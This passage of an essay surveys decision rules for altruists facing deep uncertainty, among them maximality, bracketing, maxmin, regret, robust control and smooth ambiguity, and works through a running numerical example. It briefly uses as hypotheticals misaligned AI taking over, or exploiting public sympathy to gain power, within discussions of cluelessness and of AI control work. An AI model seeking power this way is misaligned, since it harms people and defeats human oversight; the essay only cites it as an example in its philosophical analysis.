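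The same reasoning applies to other charities that improve health in poor countries. Mogensen doubts that projects aimed directly at the far future do better, because nobody can observe whether they achieve their ultimate aims, and the idea that people could deliberately improve the long-run course of civilisation hardly existed before the Enlightenment. He suspects that a donor who uses a representor and maximality will not be obliged to support these projects either.

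Mogensen admits that he cannot prove a rational donor's representor must be so wide, and he relies on an intuition that he thinks most people share. He doesn't insist that maximality is correct, and he is inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are right. But he knows of no decision theory that gives long-run effects proper weight, supports those rankings and doesn't understate how uncertain everyone is.

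### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Mogensen's donor can at least list the effects that might matter. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that effects missing from the list make the problem worse. He divides the future into hypotheses people have thought of and a catch-all for everything else. The hypotheses are coarse. For example, "Misaligned AI takes over" covers both a future in which AI systems fill the reachable universe with paperclips and one in which they leave humans 1% of it. One probability function might weight these two futures 0.8 and 0.2, and another 0.2 and 0.8. DiGiovanni calculates each strategy's expected value under every such function and compares strategies by maximality.

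The catch-all is harder to handle, because agents have to judge its contents from the hypotheses they happen to have found. DiGiovanni's example is a campaign for the welfare of digital minds, meaning AI systems that might be able to suffer. A campaigner learns of a new danger, that misaligned AI systems could exploit the public's sympathy to gain power. Whether this should make the campaigner more pessimistic about undiscovered dangers depends on how likely people are to notice harmful effects rather than helpful ones. People who like to take action may think mostly of reasons to act, while cautious people may think mostly of what could go wrong. Nobody knows which bias is stronger, so the campaigner can't justify an exact correction.

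This can leave a comparison open even if everything the agent has thought of clearly favours one side. Suppose the agent in the running example could fix *q* at 0.53, which makes acting better by 21.8. If it can say only that the remaining possibilities add between −30 and +30, the expected difference ranges from −8.2 to +51.8.

Dickens would answer that unknown effects balance in expectation. In a 2026 restatement of his argument, DiGiovanni replies that each new discovery should change an agent's view of what it has yet to discover, which breaks the symmetry. Expecting future discoveries isn't enough to break it, since an agent can expect the unknown effects to sum to zero today while knowing that it will learn something tomorrow. The reply is stronger for discoveries already made. Someone who has found several considerations that reversed a verdict has evidence about those still undiscovered,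 and there is no obvious reason for that evidence to imply an expected sum of exactly zero.

DiGiovanni argues that dividing the future more finely doesn't solve the problem, because the number of categories grows exponentially with the number of features used to define them, and each category needs its own catch-all. He illustrates this with work on AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned. He suggests that this work might lower the chance that AI systems disempower humans and colonise space by as much as two percentage points, or raise it by as much as one, because AI companies might become complacent about safety. He admits inventing these figures, but argues that nobody has grounds for a narrower range. Even a project that achieved its immediate aim could turn out badly, because it is unclear how much better a future under human control would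 be.

Greaves and William MacAskill disagree with Kollin and colleagues about how wide the ranges should be. In a passage that Kollin and colleagues quote, they doubt that any reasonable representor includes a function on which work to reduce AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100. Kollin and colleagues think this is overconfident, because attempts to prevent disasters can backfire. Cutting nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence, and research meant to prevent pandemics might help someone build a biological weapon. These examples show that the effect could be negative, but not that a negative expected value is reasonable given all the evidence. Greaves and MacAskill deny that it is, and neither side has a method for settling the question.

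If DiGiovanni is right that people have no impartial reason to prefer any action to any other, they also have no impartial reason to prefer doing nothing, since inaction has unforeseeable effects too. DiGiovanni adds that other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide someone who accepts the argument.

### Third options and coin tosses

Aldred and Tremlett report that Elliott Thornley won first prize in the competition Dickens entered, with an argument that an agent can rule out more than DiGiovanni thinks once it considers additional options and random choices between them.

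We can add a third option, opposing, to the running example. It brings the same ordinary gain as acting but has the opposite stakes, gaining 10,000 under the unfavourable version and losing 10,000 under the favourable one. The agent could also toss a fair coin, then act on heads and oppose on tails.

| *q* | Act | Oppose | Wait | Toss the coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | −30.2 | +49.8 | 0 | +9.8 |
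| 0.50 | +9.8 | +9.8 | 0 | +9.8 |
| 0.60 | +49.8 | −30.2 | 0 | +9.8 |

Waiting is never the best option, whatever the value of *q*. Maximality still permits it when the agent can't toss the coin, because acting is worse than waiting at one end of the range and opposing is worse at the other. If the agent can toss the coin, maximality rules out waiting, because tossing is worth 9.8 for every *q*. More generally, under standard assumptions, if an option is not the best under any function in the representor, some random mixture of the other options is better under all of them. But if an option is the only best one under some function, nothing can be better than it under every function.

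Thornley therefore recommends choosing an option that is uniquely best under at least one function in the representor. The agent can find such an option by using the credences it would give if forced to name numbers. This is close to acting on its best guess, though it has no reason to think that guess better than the alternatives.

Thornley tries to rule options out by comparing each one with slight variations on it. To pass this test, a $5 gift to a wish charity would have to be better than gifts of $4.99 and $5.01, and it is hard to see how reflection could show that. But if a cent makes no difference, the three gifts are equally good, so failing the test doesn't show that the $5 gift is worse than any other option.

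Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, thought the argument neat but was not persuaded. In the comments that Aldred and Tremlett published, he says that being best under one function is very weak support for an option, because the same option may be terrible under another. For example, continuing to work for a relatively responsible AI company might be best under one function and terrible under another that favours campaigning for a pause. Clifton would not let such weak support override other plausible moral views. He also doubts that an agent with a representor has to prefer the coin toss, because the agent knows before tossing that it will then have to either act or oppose, and that it ranks neither of these above waiting.

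The argument also depends on the agent having something like the opposing option. If the agent can only act or wait, each is best for some values of *q*, and Thornley's rule permits both. Mogensen considered a similar possibility in 2019. If bed nets do harm by increasing the population, then funding family planning should do more good than granting wishes, so granting wishes might never be a donor's best choice. But he was unsure whether there is strong enough evidence that any family planning programme works and has no harmful side effects.

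### Bracketing

Many people would say that a donor choosing between nets and wishes should decide by the benefits to the children and ignore the effects nobody can judge. Kollin and colleagues call this bracketing and formulate it as two exact rules. Both start by dividing an option's consequences among beneficiaries, which can be people, moments in people's lives or regions of space and time.

The table adapts their version of Mogensen's case. If the world runs out of resources, future generations will be at −100 instead of +50. The chance of this is 0.3 if the donor grants the wish, but it could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8 if the donor funds nets.

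| Beneficiary | Nets | Wish | Nets minus wish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child at risk of malaria | 10 | 0 | +10 |
| Critically ill child | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Future generations | −70 to +20 | +5 | −75 to +15 |
| Everyone together | −60 to +30 | +6 | −66 to +24 |

Kollin and colleagues set the lower limit at 0.3 rather than 0.2. With that limit, the nets could never be better than the wish for future generations, so under the paper's definitions their row would count against the nets instead of staying open.

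Under maximality, the donor may choose either option, because the total could favour the nets or the wish. Bottom-up bracketing compares the options for one beneficiary at a time. Under every probability function, the nets are better for one child and the wish is better for the other. Which option is better for future generations depends on the function, so the donor sets them aside. The rows for the two children add up to +9, so the donor should fund the nets.

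In top-down bracketing, the donor considers every possible group of beneficiaries and asks whether one option is at least as good for the group as a whole under every function. The donor then keeps each group that passes this test and that nobody else could join without making the comparison open. Here the only such group is the two children together, and the nets are better for them by 9. When there are several such groups, the donor should prefer an option if it is better for at least one of them and worse for none.

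Kollin and colleagues think people can usually judge effects on those alive now better than effects on the distant future, so they conclude that bracketing favours causes with near-term benefits.

### How bracketing differs from cancelling

In the running example, suppose the ordinary gain goes to people the agent can identify, and the unstable hypothesis affects only everybody else, whom the agent treats as one beneficiary. With *q* between 0.4 and 0.6, acting is worth +9.8 to the identifiable people and between −40 and +40 to everybody else. An agent that brackets everybody else counts only the +9.8 and acts. An agent that sets *q* at 0.50 also gets +9.8, because the two versions of the hypothesis cancel.

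The two agents believe different things, however. The one that cancels thinks the expected effect on everybody else is exactly zero. The one that brackets makes no estimate, zero or otherwise, of what the effects it leaves out add up to. It thinks they could favour either option and that, because it can't tell which, they give it no reason to choose one over the other.

New evidence can lead the two agents to choose differently. Suppose they learn something that lowers every value of *q* by 0.03. The cancelling agent now has a *q* of 0.47 and should wait. The other agent's range moves to between 0.37 and 0.57, so the effect on everybody else lies between −52 and +28. Because that effect could still be positive or negative, the agent still leaves it out and acts. If stronger evidence moved the range to between 0.30 and 0.48, acting would harm everybody else under every function, and the agent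 could no longer leave them out. The total would then run from −70.2 to +1.8, and the agent could either act or wait.

DiGiovanni once doubted that a verdict reached by bracketing is as compelling as one reached by cancelling, because he still cares about the effects he has set aside. In reply, *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) describes an act that saves one life and has exactly even chances of doing enormous good or enormous harm later. One of these will happen, so the effects cancel only in expectation, yet this doesn't weaken the case for saving the life. This case differs from bracketing, however, because the agent can say that saving the life has the higher expected value. An agent that brackets can't say this, since the act has a lower expected value than the alternative under some probability functions in its representor.

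### A better total in every state

Kollin and colleagues prefer top-down bracketing because bottom-up bracketing can recommend an option that is certain to produce a lower total. In their example, the results of choosing A or B depend on which of two states the world is in. The agent has no idea which state holds, so its representor includes every probability from 0 to 1.

| | A, state 1 | A, state 2 | B, state 1 | B, state 2 |
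|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Person 3 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 11 | 20 | 20 |

Person 1 is better off with A in both states. Person 2 is better off with A in state 1 and B in state 2, while person 3 is better off with B in state 1 and A in state 2. Bottom-up bracketing sets persons 2 and 3 aside and chooses A for the sake of person 1. But B has the higher total in both states, so this choice violates statewise dominance, the principle that an option is better if its total is at least as high in every state and higher in some state. Top-down bracketing chooses B because the comparison for all three people together is settled.

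Top-down bracketing has an odd feature of its own. If we add a person 4 with the same results as person 1, it favours A for persons 1 and 2 as a pair and for persons 3 and 4 as a pair, but B for all four together. Kollin and colleagues accept this, because persons 2 and 3 provide a strong reason for B only when the agent considers them together.

*Impartial Partially* defends A. On this view, the reasons for helping people come from individuals, so an agent should ask what each person has at stake before adding anything up. Person 1 could object to B. Given what the agent knows, Persons 2 and 3 could not object to either option, so nobody has a complaint against A. The essay supports this view with an example of infinitely many people, one at each whole-number level of welfare, negative as well as positive. If everyone moves up by 100, there is still exactly one person at each level, so someone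 who looks only at the overall distribution would see no improvement, although everyone is better off.

The infinite case shows that looking only at the distribution can hide something important. In the finite case, looking at people one at a time hides the fact that B is certain to give 20 to either person 2 or person 3. Mogensen made a related objection in the judges' comments that Aldred and Tremlett published. He calls whoever would be at 20 under B "Twiggy". Twiggy is certain to be worse off under A. If the agent counts Twiggy as a beneficiary, along with person 1 and whoever would be at 10 under A, nobody's comparison is open any more. Bottom-up bracketing then adds up all three and chooses B. The verdict changes because the agent describes the same people differently, much as the value of *q* changed when agents divided up the same possibilities differently.

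DiGiovanni, who co-wrote the paper that rejected bottom-up bracketing, said the essay had moved him towards it. He would have preferred a version that treats moments in a person's life, rather than whole persons, as the source of reasons.

### Ranking options in a circle

Both kinds of bracketing can rank A above B, B above C and C above A. Kollin and colleagues give an example of this in which the agent again has no idea which state holds.

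| Option | Person 1, either state | Person 2, state 1 | Person 2, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 20 |

When the agent compares A with B, person 2's preference depends on the state, so the agent sets person 2 aside and chooses A for person 1's sake. It chooses B over C for the same reason. But when it compares C with A, person 2 is better off with C in both states, by 8 or 10. This outweighs person 1's loss of 2, so the agent chooses C. The choices form a circle because the agent leaves person 2 out of the first two comparisons but not the third.

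An agent with such a ranking may give something up for nothing. Suppose it has A and will receive up to three offers: a slightly worse version of A, then B, then C. Accepting one ends the series. Reasoning backwards, the agent sees that it would accept C in place of A at the last offer. It would therefore accept B at the second, because it ranks B above C. So its choice at the first offer is between B and the worse version of A, and it ranks the worse version of A higher. It accepts that version, although it could have kept A.

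Kollin and colleagues reply that the agent should compare whole plans, and should first discard any plan that leads it to choose an option with a lower total than an available alternative under every probability function. This rules out both keeping A to the end and accepting the worse version of A, because C has a higher total than either in both states. The remaining plans end in B or C, and bracketing favours B. The agent therefore refuses the first offer and accepts the second, so it does not trade A for the worse version of A.

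A drawback of this reply is that the agent turns down the worse version of A to get B, even though bracketing ranks B below that version when it compares only those two. Kollin and colleagues accept this because they think a settled comparison of totals should come before bracketing. They are not confident that they have found the best way to extend bracketing to a series of choices. Their rule may fail to recommend gathering information that would let the agent judge effects it now leaves out. That would be a serious weakness in a rule for unstable hypotheses, since learning which version is correct can be worth far more than acting at once.

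### Who the beneficiaries are

The examples so far assume that the same people will exist whatever the agent does. But real choices affect who will be born, as in Greaves's story of the old woman crossing the road. Clifton raised this problem in a comment on Impartial Partially's essay. Alice, for example, might exist and be happy only if the agent does A. If never existing counts as a welfare of zero, Alice's prospects favour A, while the prospects of other possible people favour B. The agent cannot set any of these people aside, so it must again weigh two enormous groups against each other.

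Impartial Partially doubts that people who never exist have any level of welfare, which might allow the agent to leave Alice out. But if Alice's life would be full of suffering, that is surely a reason not to create her. Impartial Partially therefore accepts that bracketing leaves some choices open. Bracketing over regions of space and time instead of people would avoid the difficulty, because the regions exist whatever the agent does. Clifton has argued that using regions makes bracketing much more likely to give advice, but concedes that regions don't seem to matter morally. In the judges' comments that Aldred and Tremlett published, DiGiovanni says he is pessimistic that the best-motivated versions of bracketing will give much practical guidance. Donating to the Against Malaria Foundation seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and nobody can judge whether the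 good outweighs the bad.

The running example has the same difficulty. Bracketing recommended acting only because everybody else counted as a single beneficiary, who might gain or lose. Suppose instead that one group would gain 10,000 under the favourable version and a different group would lose 10,000 under the unfavourable version. With *q* between 0.4 and 0.6, acting is worth between +80 and +120 to the first group and between −120 and −80 to the second. Both signs are clear, so bottom-up bracketing leaves nobody out, and the total again runs from −30.2 to +49.8. Top-down bracketing yields two largest groups, one combining the identifiable people with those who might gain and the other combining them with those who might lose. Acting is better for one of these groups and waiting is better for the other. Under either rule, the agent may act or wait.

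## Guarding against the worst plausible version

If an agent can say only that *q* lies between 0.4 and 0.6, maximality allows it either to act or to wait. To get a definite answer without settling on one value of *q*, the agent can judge each option by how badly it might do within that range. Economists have developed several versions of this idea, partly to explain how people react to unknown probabilities and partly to help policymakers who distrust their own models.

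### Known and unknown urns

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described choices in which many reasonable people do not act as if they were maximising expected value under any probabilities. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, begin with one of these choices. Two urns each hold 100 balls, and every ball is red or black. Urn A holds 50 of each colour, but the mix in urn B is not disclosed. A person names a colour and an urn, and wins $100 if a ball drawn from that urn has that colour. People typically do not mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on urn A.

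No probabilities fit this pattern. Someone who prefers betting on red from urn A to betting on red from urn B must think the chance of red from B is below one half. By the same reasoning, they must think the chance of black from B is below one half, but the two chances must add up to 1. An agent that used evidential symmetry would set both at one half and be indifferent between the urns.

A second urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Adding yellow to both bets reverses their preference, even though it adds the same prize to each if a yellow ball is drawn. This violates the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, under which a choice between two options should not depend on cases where both pay the same.

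Ellsberg tried the bets on leading theorists and gave them time to reconsider. Paul Samuelson and Gérard Debreu followed Savage's principles, while Jacob Marschak cheerfully violated them. Savage himself violated them when he took the test in 1958, though less cheerfully. A minority consistently preferred the unknown urn, and Ellsberg thought them no less reasonable than the majority. These choices are therefore good evidence that careful people treat known and unknown probabilities differently, but they don't show that anyone ought to prefer the known ones.

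### The maxmin rule

Gilboa and Schmeidler explain the majority's choice by supposing that people know too little about urn B to form a single prior. They consider a set of priors instead, and rate each bet by its lowest expected utility over the set. If the chance of red from urn B could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, a bet on either colour has an expected prize of at least $40, against $50 for urn A. In general, the rule is to choose the option with the highest value of

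min EV(*a*, *P*), taken over every *P* in the set.

In the running example, the expected value of acting ranges from −30.2 to +49.8, so a maxmin agent rates acting at −30.2. Waiting is worth 0 under every function, so the agent waits.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality* connects maxmin to the incomplete ranking behind maximality. It calls a choice objectively rational if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every prior in the set, and subjectively rational if its lowest expected utility across those priors is at least as high as the alternative's. Neither acting nor waiting is objectively rational here, because the priors disagree about which is better. Maxmin resolves such disagreements cautiously, by comparing the lowest expected utility of each option.

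Gilboa and Schmeidler also proved which preferences the rule can represent. They kept several standard assumptions, including completeness and transitivity, but weakened independence. Independence requires that someone who prefers *f* to *g* also prefer a lottery between *f* and any third option *h* to the same lottery between *g* and *h*. They require this only when *h* gives the same result in every state of the world. They also assume uncertainty aversion, which means that if two options are equally good, a lottery between them with known odds is at least as good as either.

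Hedging explains the change. Someone who lets a fair coin choose the colour has an even chance of winning from urn B, whatever it contains. Similarly, a maxmin agent that can commit to tossing a coin between acting and opposing will prefer the toss to waiting, even though acting and opposing each have a worst case of −30.2 on their own.

According to the theorem, anyone whose preferences meet these conditions chooses as if they had a set of priors and picked the option whose lowest expected utility across that set was highest. The set may contain just one prior, in which case the person simply maximises expected utility. The theorem therefore doesn't determine how wide an agent's range for *q* should be, and an agent that wants to use the rule has to set the range some other way.

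The decision now depends on the bottom of the range. If the range starts at 0.48, acting is worth at least +1.8 and the agent acts. If it starts at 0.47, the worst case is −2.2 and the agent waits, even if the range extends up to 0.99, where acting is worth +205.8. This sensitivity does no harm when the range is clearly wide, because the agent waits whether the bottom is 0.30 or 0.45. But when the range starts close to the break-even value of 0.4755, a small change in the bottom flips the decision, just as a small change in the agent's best guess did.

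Ellsberg himself had doubts about pure caution. In 1956 he argued that minimising the greatest possible loss suits only a "reluctant duelist", someone forced to make a decision who wants to come out of it with as little damage as possible. His 1961 article proposed a compromise. The agent picks the most plausible function in its set, gives the resulting expected value a weight ρ that reflects its confidence in that function, and gives the lowest expected value the remaining weight. If the agent in the running example finds 0.50 the most plausible value of *q*, acting scores

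9.8ρ − 30.2(1 − ρ),

which is positive when ρ is above about 0.755. An agent that is 70% confident in its best guess, in this sense, would still wait.

### Minimising regret

Savage had proposed a different kind of caution in 1951. An option's regret, under a given probability function, is how much worse it does than the best available option under that function. The agent chooses the option whose greatest regret is smallest.

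| | Regret if *q* is 0.4 | Regret if *q* is 0.6 | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 30.2 | 0 | 30.2 |
| Wait | 0 | 49.8 | 49.8 |

Under minimax regret, the agent should act, because missing the possible gain would be worse than suffering the possible loss. Unlike maxmin, this rule counts a missed gain as a loss. With only two options, the agent needs to compare only the two ends of the range, so it acts whenever the midpoint is above 0.4755, exactly as it would if the midpoint were its best guess. Anyone who thought it arbitrary to set *q* at 0.50 may find it equally arbitrary to let the midpoint of a rough range decide.

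Regret also depends on which other options are available. If the agent can oppose as well as act or wait, then at *q* = 0.4 opposing gains 49.8 and acting loses 30.2, so the regret of acting is 80. Opposing has the same maximum regret, at *q* = 0.6, while the maximum for waiting is still 49.8, so the agent now waits. Adding the option to oppose changed the agent's choice between acting and waiting, even though the agent doesn't take that option and its availability provides no evidence about *q*.

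### Robust control

Maxmin treats all functions inside the set equally and ignores those outside it. Robust control replaces this sharp boundary with a penalty that grows with distance. Control theorists developed it to keep a system working when its model is slightly wrong. *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* (Hansen and Sargent, 2023) combines it with statistical decision theory for economists who are unsure about their models.

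The agent starts with a reference model, *r*, which it regards as a good approximation but does not fully trust. It then imagines an opponent who replaces *r* with another model, *p*, to make the chosen option do badly. The opponent pays for moving away from *r*, and the price depends on relative entropy, a measure of how different two probability distributions are:

R(*p*‖*r*) = Σ *p*(*x*) log[*p*(*x*)/*r*(*x*)].

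This is zero when the two models are identical, and large when *p* gives a high probability to outcomes that *r* makes very unlikely. If *u* is the payoff and θ is the price of each unit of entropy, the agent values an option at

min over *p* of { E*ₚ*[*u*] + θR(*p*‖*r*) }.

The minimum has a simple form. Let *p\** be the model that multiplies each reference probability *r*(*x*) by exp(−*u*(*x*)/θ) and then divides by a constant, *Z*, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting it into the expression in braces turns that expression into θR(*p*‖*p\**) − θ log *Z*. Relative entropy is never negative and is zero only when *p* equals *p\**, so the opponent does best by choosing *p\**. Since *Z* is the average of exp(−*u*/θ) under the reference model, the option is worth

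−θ log E[exp(−*u*/θ)].

The opponent can choose any model if it accepts a large enough penalty, but a high θ makes the penalty too large for all but the models closest to the reference model. *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers* (Christensen, 2019) notes that the value approaches ordinary expected utility as θ goes to infinity. The table applies the formula to acting, with *q* = 0.50 in the reference model.

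| θ | Favourable version's probability under *p\** | Unfavourable version's probability under *p\** | Value of acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 1.00% | 1.00% | +9.8 |
| 200,000 | 0.95% | 1.05% | +4.8 |
| 100,000 | 0.90% | 1.11% | −0.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.36% | 2.69% | −98 |

Waiting is worth 0 at every θ, so the agent acts when θ is above roughly 102,000 and waits when it is below. For large θ, the formula subtracts approximately the payoff's variance divided by 2θ. The variance here is about 2 million, so at θ = 200,000 the deduction is about 5.

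The agent can also limit the opponent to models within a fixed entropy of *r*, with no penalty for using any of them. Christensen explains that θ then becomes the multiplier on that limit, so both versions of the problem can have the same worst-case model. They can still lead to different choices. At θ = 200,000, acting has an expected value of −0.2 under the worst-case model. The penalty version adds back the penalty of 5.0, so the agent values acting at +4.8. If the agent instead sets a limit equal to that model's distance from *r*, it adds nothing back, values acting at −0.2, and waits. QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?*, a lecture on robust control in economics, also derives a deduction twice as large in the limit version as in the penalty version, using a model of national consumption.

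### Doubt and dislike of risk

A further difficulty is that the formula uses only the payoffs and their reference probabilities. At θ = 10,000, it therefore also gives a value of −98 to a fair coin flip between gaining and losing 10,000, although the agent has excellent evidence about the coin. QuantEcon shows that an agent who fears that its model is wrong can be indistinguishable from one who trusts the model completely and dislikes risk.

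To treat the coin differently, the agent has to specify which probabilities it trusts. Suppose it lets the opponent change the probability that anyone tosses the coin, but not the chance of heads. The toss is then worth 0 on average whatever the opponent does, and the whole gamble is worth about +9.8 even at θ = 10,000. *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (2026) proves that an agent's doubts about which model is right and about the probabilities within each model merge into one entropy formula if and only if the same parameter governs both. An agent that wants to treat an unstable hypothesis more cautiously than a coin therefore needs at least two parameters.

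An opponent who makes the unfavourable version more likely differs from a gloomy belief because a robust agent's pessimism depends on the option it is judging. At θ = 10,000 the worst-case model gives the unstable hypothesis a probability of 3.1% and sets *q* at 0.12. When the agent considers opposing, the opponent moves *q* up to 0.88, because opposing loses under the favourable version, so no single belief makes both options look this bad. Still, an agent that really believed the first model would also wait, and Christensen finds that data on an agent's choices cannot separately identify its reference model and its degree of caution.

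### Choosing the penalty

Few people could say whether their θ is 10,000 or 200,000. Barillas, Hansen and Sargent suggested in 2009 that an agent should fear only those models that the available data could not easily rule out. In QuantEcon's account of the method, the agent first works out the worst-case model for a given θ. It then imagines a statistician who sees a sample of a given length and picks either the reference model or the worst-case model, whichever makes the sample more likely. The detection-error probability is how often the statistician picks the wrong model, averaged over the cases where each model is true. If this probability is near 0.5, the data hardly distinguish the models, so the fear is hard to dismiss. If it is very low, θ is too small, because the agent is worrying about a model that its data could easily rule out.

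The lecture applies this to 235 quarters of American consumption. In one reference model, consumption growth varies randomly around an average of 0.495% a quarter. If the agent accepts a detection-error probability of 10%, the worst-case model lowers average growth to about 0.41%. This small change has large effects because it lasts forever.

To explain why shares had returned so much more than safe assets, Thomas Tallarini needed a risk-aversion coefficient of about 50 in this model, or about 75 in one where consumption returns to a steady trend. Robert Lucas objected that nobody shows such caution when buying insurance or choosing a portfolio. Barillas, Hansen and Sargent replied that much of the apparent risk aversion could be doubt about the model. By QuantEcon's formulas, the coefficient of 75 corresponds to a detection-error probability of about 28%, but the coefficient of 50 corresponds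 to only about 3%. The reply is therefore more convincing in the model with a steady trend, because in the other model the agent would have to fear an alternative that six decades of data make fairly easy to reject.

This way of choosing θ works much worse for unstable hypotheses. If the statistician could observe the running example's gamble once, the detection-error probability at θ = 10,000 would be about 49%, because the unstable hypothesis would usually turn out to be false and neither model would gain much support. With no observations, the probability is 50% for every θ. Economists can use growth data to limit how much they should fear, but nobody has a series of past simulations or far futures to set a similar limit.

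### Doubting every model at once

An agent may be unsure which of its models is right, or it may suspect that none of them is. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, calls the first ambiguity and the second misspecification, and reserves "risk" for uncertainty about outcomes within one fully specified model. A range for *q* represents ambiguity. If the agent's model leaves out a harmful causal channel, the model is misspecified, and may remain so even with the widest possible range for *q*.

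*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2021) gives a rule that handles both. The agent has a set of structured models, each of which it can defend on scientific or other substantive grounds. It also considers nearby unstructured models, which have no theory behind them and only represent ways the structured ones might be wrong. For each option, the agent uses the entropy penalty to calculate a robust value with each structured model as the reference, then takes the lowest of these values. The table shows the results for acting.

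| Structured models | Agent not worried that all are wrong | Agent worried that all are wrong (θ = 100,000) |
|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0.50 only | +9.8 | −0.2 |
| *q* from 0.48 to 0.52 | +1.8 | −8.2 |
| *q* from 0.40 to 0.60 | −30.2 | −40.3 |

The middle column is ordinary maxmin. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues describe a maxmin agent as "misspecification neutral" because it guards against every model on its list but does not worry that the list is incomplete. In the second row, an agent that trusts its list acts, while one that fears the whole list is wrong waits, even though both have the same models and payoffs.

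In the mathematics, it is easy to confuse errors in the models with uncertainty about which prior to place over them. The entropy penalty was originally meant to deal with errors in the models, but Hansen and Sargent now argue that the assumptions other economists used to justify it actually describe uncertainty about the prior.

Some evidence suggests that the distinction matters to people as well as theorists. In an experiment published in 2023, Aydogan, Berger, Bosetti and Liu measured attitudes to risk, ambiguity and misspecification separately in three groups of subjects, and found that people treated these three kinds of uncertainty differently. Like the urns, this is evidence about how people choose, and it doesn't show how much an agent should give up to protect itself against unknown errors.

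An entropy penalty also protects only against errors in models that are statistically close to the agent's own, and the most important error may not be among them. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues quote the statistician George Box's warning against being "concerned about mice when there are tigers abroad". Relative entropy becomes infinite when a model gives any probability to an outcome that the reference model rules out. If acting could lose a million, but every structured model gives that outcome a probability of zero, no finite θ will make the agent consider it.

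### Smooth ambiguity

Maxmin moves abruptly from ignoring a function to letting it decide the matter. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed a more gradual rule in 2005, which Formenti describes as the closest in spirit to ordinary Bayesian choice. The agent gives weights, μ, to the probability functions in its set. It calculates an option's expected utility under each function, transforms each result with a function φ, and averages:

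∫ φ(EV(*a*, *P*)) dμ(*P*).

If φ is a straight line, the weights combine with the probabilities and the agent maximises expected utility. If φ curves downwards, a bad result under one function counts for more than an equally large good result under another. The agent then dislikes options whose expected value varies across the functions, much as a risk-averse person dislikes a spread of outcomes.

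Suppose the agent gives equal weight to *q* = 0.4 and *q* = 0.6, and φ(*x*) = −exp(−*x*/κ), where a smaller κ means more aversion to ambiguity. Converted back into units of payoff, the value of acting is +2.0 when κ is 100, −4.7 when it is 50 and −23.3 when it is 10. This value approaches the best-guess figure of +9.8 as κ rises without limit, and the maxmin figure of −30.2 as κ falls towards zero. The agent should act if κ is above about 78.

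This rule lets the agent be cautious about the unstable hypothesis without being cautious about everything with a wide spread of payoffs. The coin is fair under every function in the set, so acting on the coin gamble is worth 9.8 under each of them, and the agent makes no deduction.

The drawback is that the agent has to supply the weights μ. Someone who refused to average 0.4 and 0.6 because any exact weights would be arbitrary will object to μ for the same reason. The rule suits an agent that has a best guess but wants its choices to reflect how weakly supported that guess is.

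### Searching for the conditions in which a plan fails

The rules so far take the list of options as given. Robert Lempert and other researchers associated with the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed a method for improving the list, called robust decision making. Analysts start with a proposed plan and look for the circumstances in which it would fail, whereas they usually predict what will happen and then choose the best response.

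The analysts first build a computer model that links assumptions to results, and choose a standard for success, such as a maximum cost. They run the plan through many combinations of assumptions without deciding which are most likely. They then use a statistical algorithm to look for a short description of the cases in which the plan missed the standard, such as a reservoir running dry when demand grows quickly and rainfall drops by more than a certain amount. The analysts change the plan to deal with those cases, test it again, and show decision-makers what each extra degree of protection would cost. Lempert, Schlesinger and Bankes applied this kind of analysis in 1996 to adaptive strategies for cutting greenhouse gases, and others have since used it to plan water supplies.

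For the running example, let *h* be the probability of the unstable hypothesis. A search over *h* and *q* would find that acting has a negative expected value whenever *q* is below

0.5 − (1 − *h*)/(2,000*h*).

The break-even value is 0.4755 when *h* is 0.02 and rises to about 0.49 when *h* is 0.05. Once the agent knows where acting fails, it can look for a plan that fails less badly, perhaps a small trial that brings half the ordinary gain but carries only a tenth of the extreme stakes.

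| Option | *q* = 0.4 | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | −30.2 | +9.8 | +49.8 |
| Small trial | +0.9 | +4.9 | +8.9 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The trial is better than waiting at every *q* in the range, so even an agent that uses only maximality can rule out waiting, and a maxmin agent will choose the trial. The trial works because it cuts the extreme stakes by a larger proportion than the ordinary gain. A plan that halved both would still have a worst case of −15.1.

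In 2007, Lempert and Myles Collins listed several meanings that analysts give to robustness, including giving up a little of the best possible performance to depend less on fragile assumptions, and keeping options open. They thought the method most useful when the uncertainty is deep, the system is too complex to judge without simulations and there are many options. With few options, the search may do no better than ordinary analysis. An agent that can only act or wait would learn where acting fails, but it could have worked that out from the formula, and it would still need a rule for choosing. The search also covers only the assumptions built into the model, so running it more times won't reveal a structural error that nobody has imagined.

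A cautious agent can still investigate before choosing. When *q* is between 0.4 and 0.6, learning which version would hold and then choosing is worth at least 83.9, while waiting without investigating is worth 0. A maxmin agent should therefore be willing to give up a good deal of value to find out which version would hold.

### When waiting is not safe

In the running example, waiting always yields 0. This was just a convenient baseline when the agent compared expected values, because only the difference between the options mattered. Maxmin ranks each option by its own worst result, so it matters which option has the uncertain payoff.

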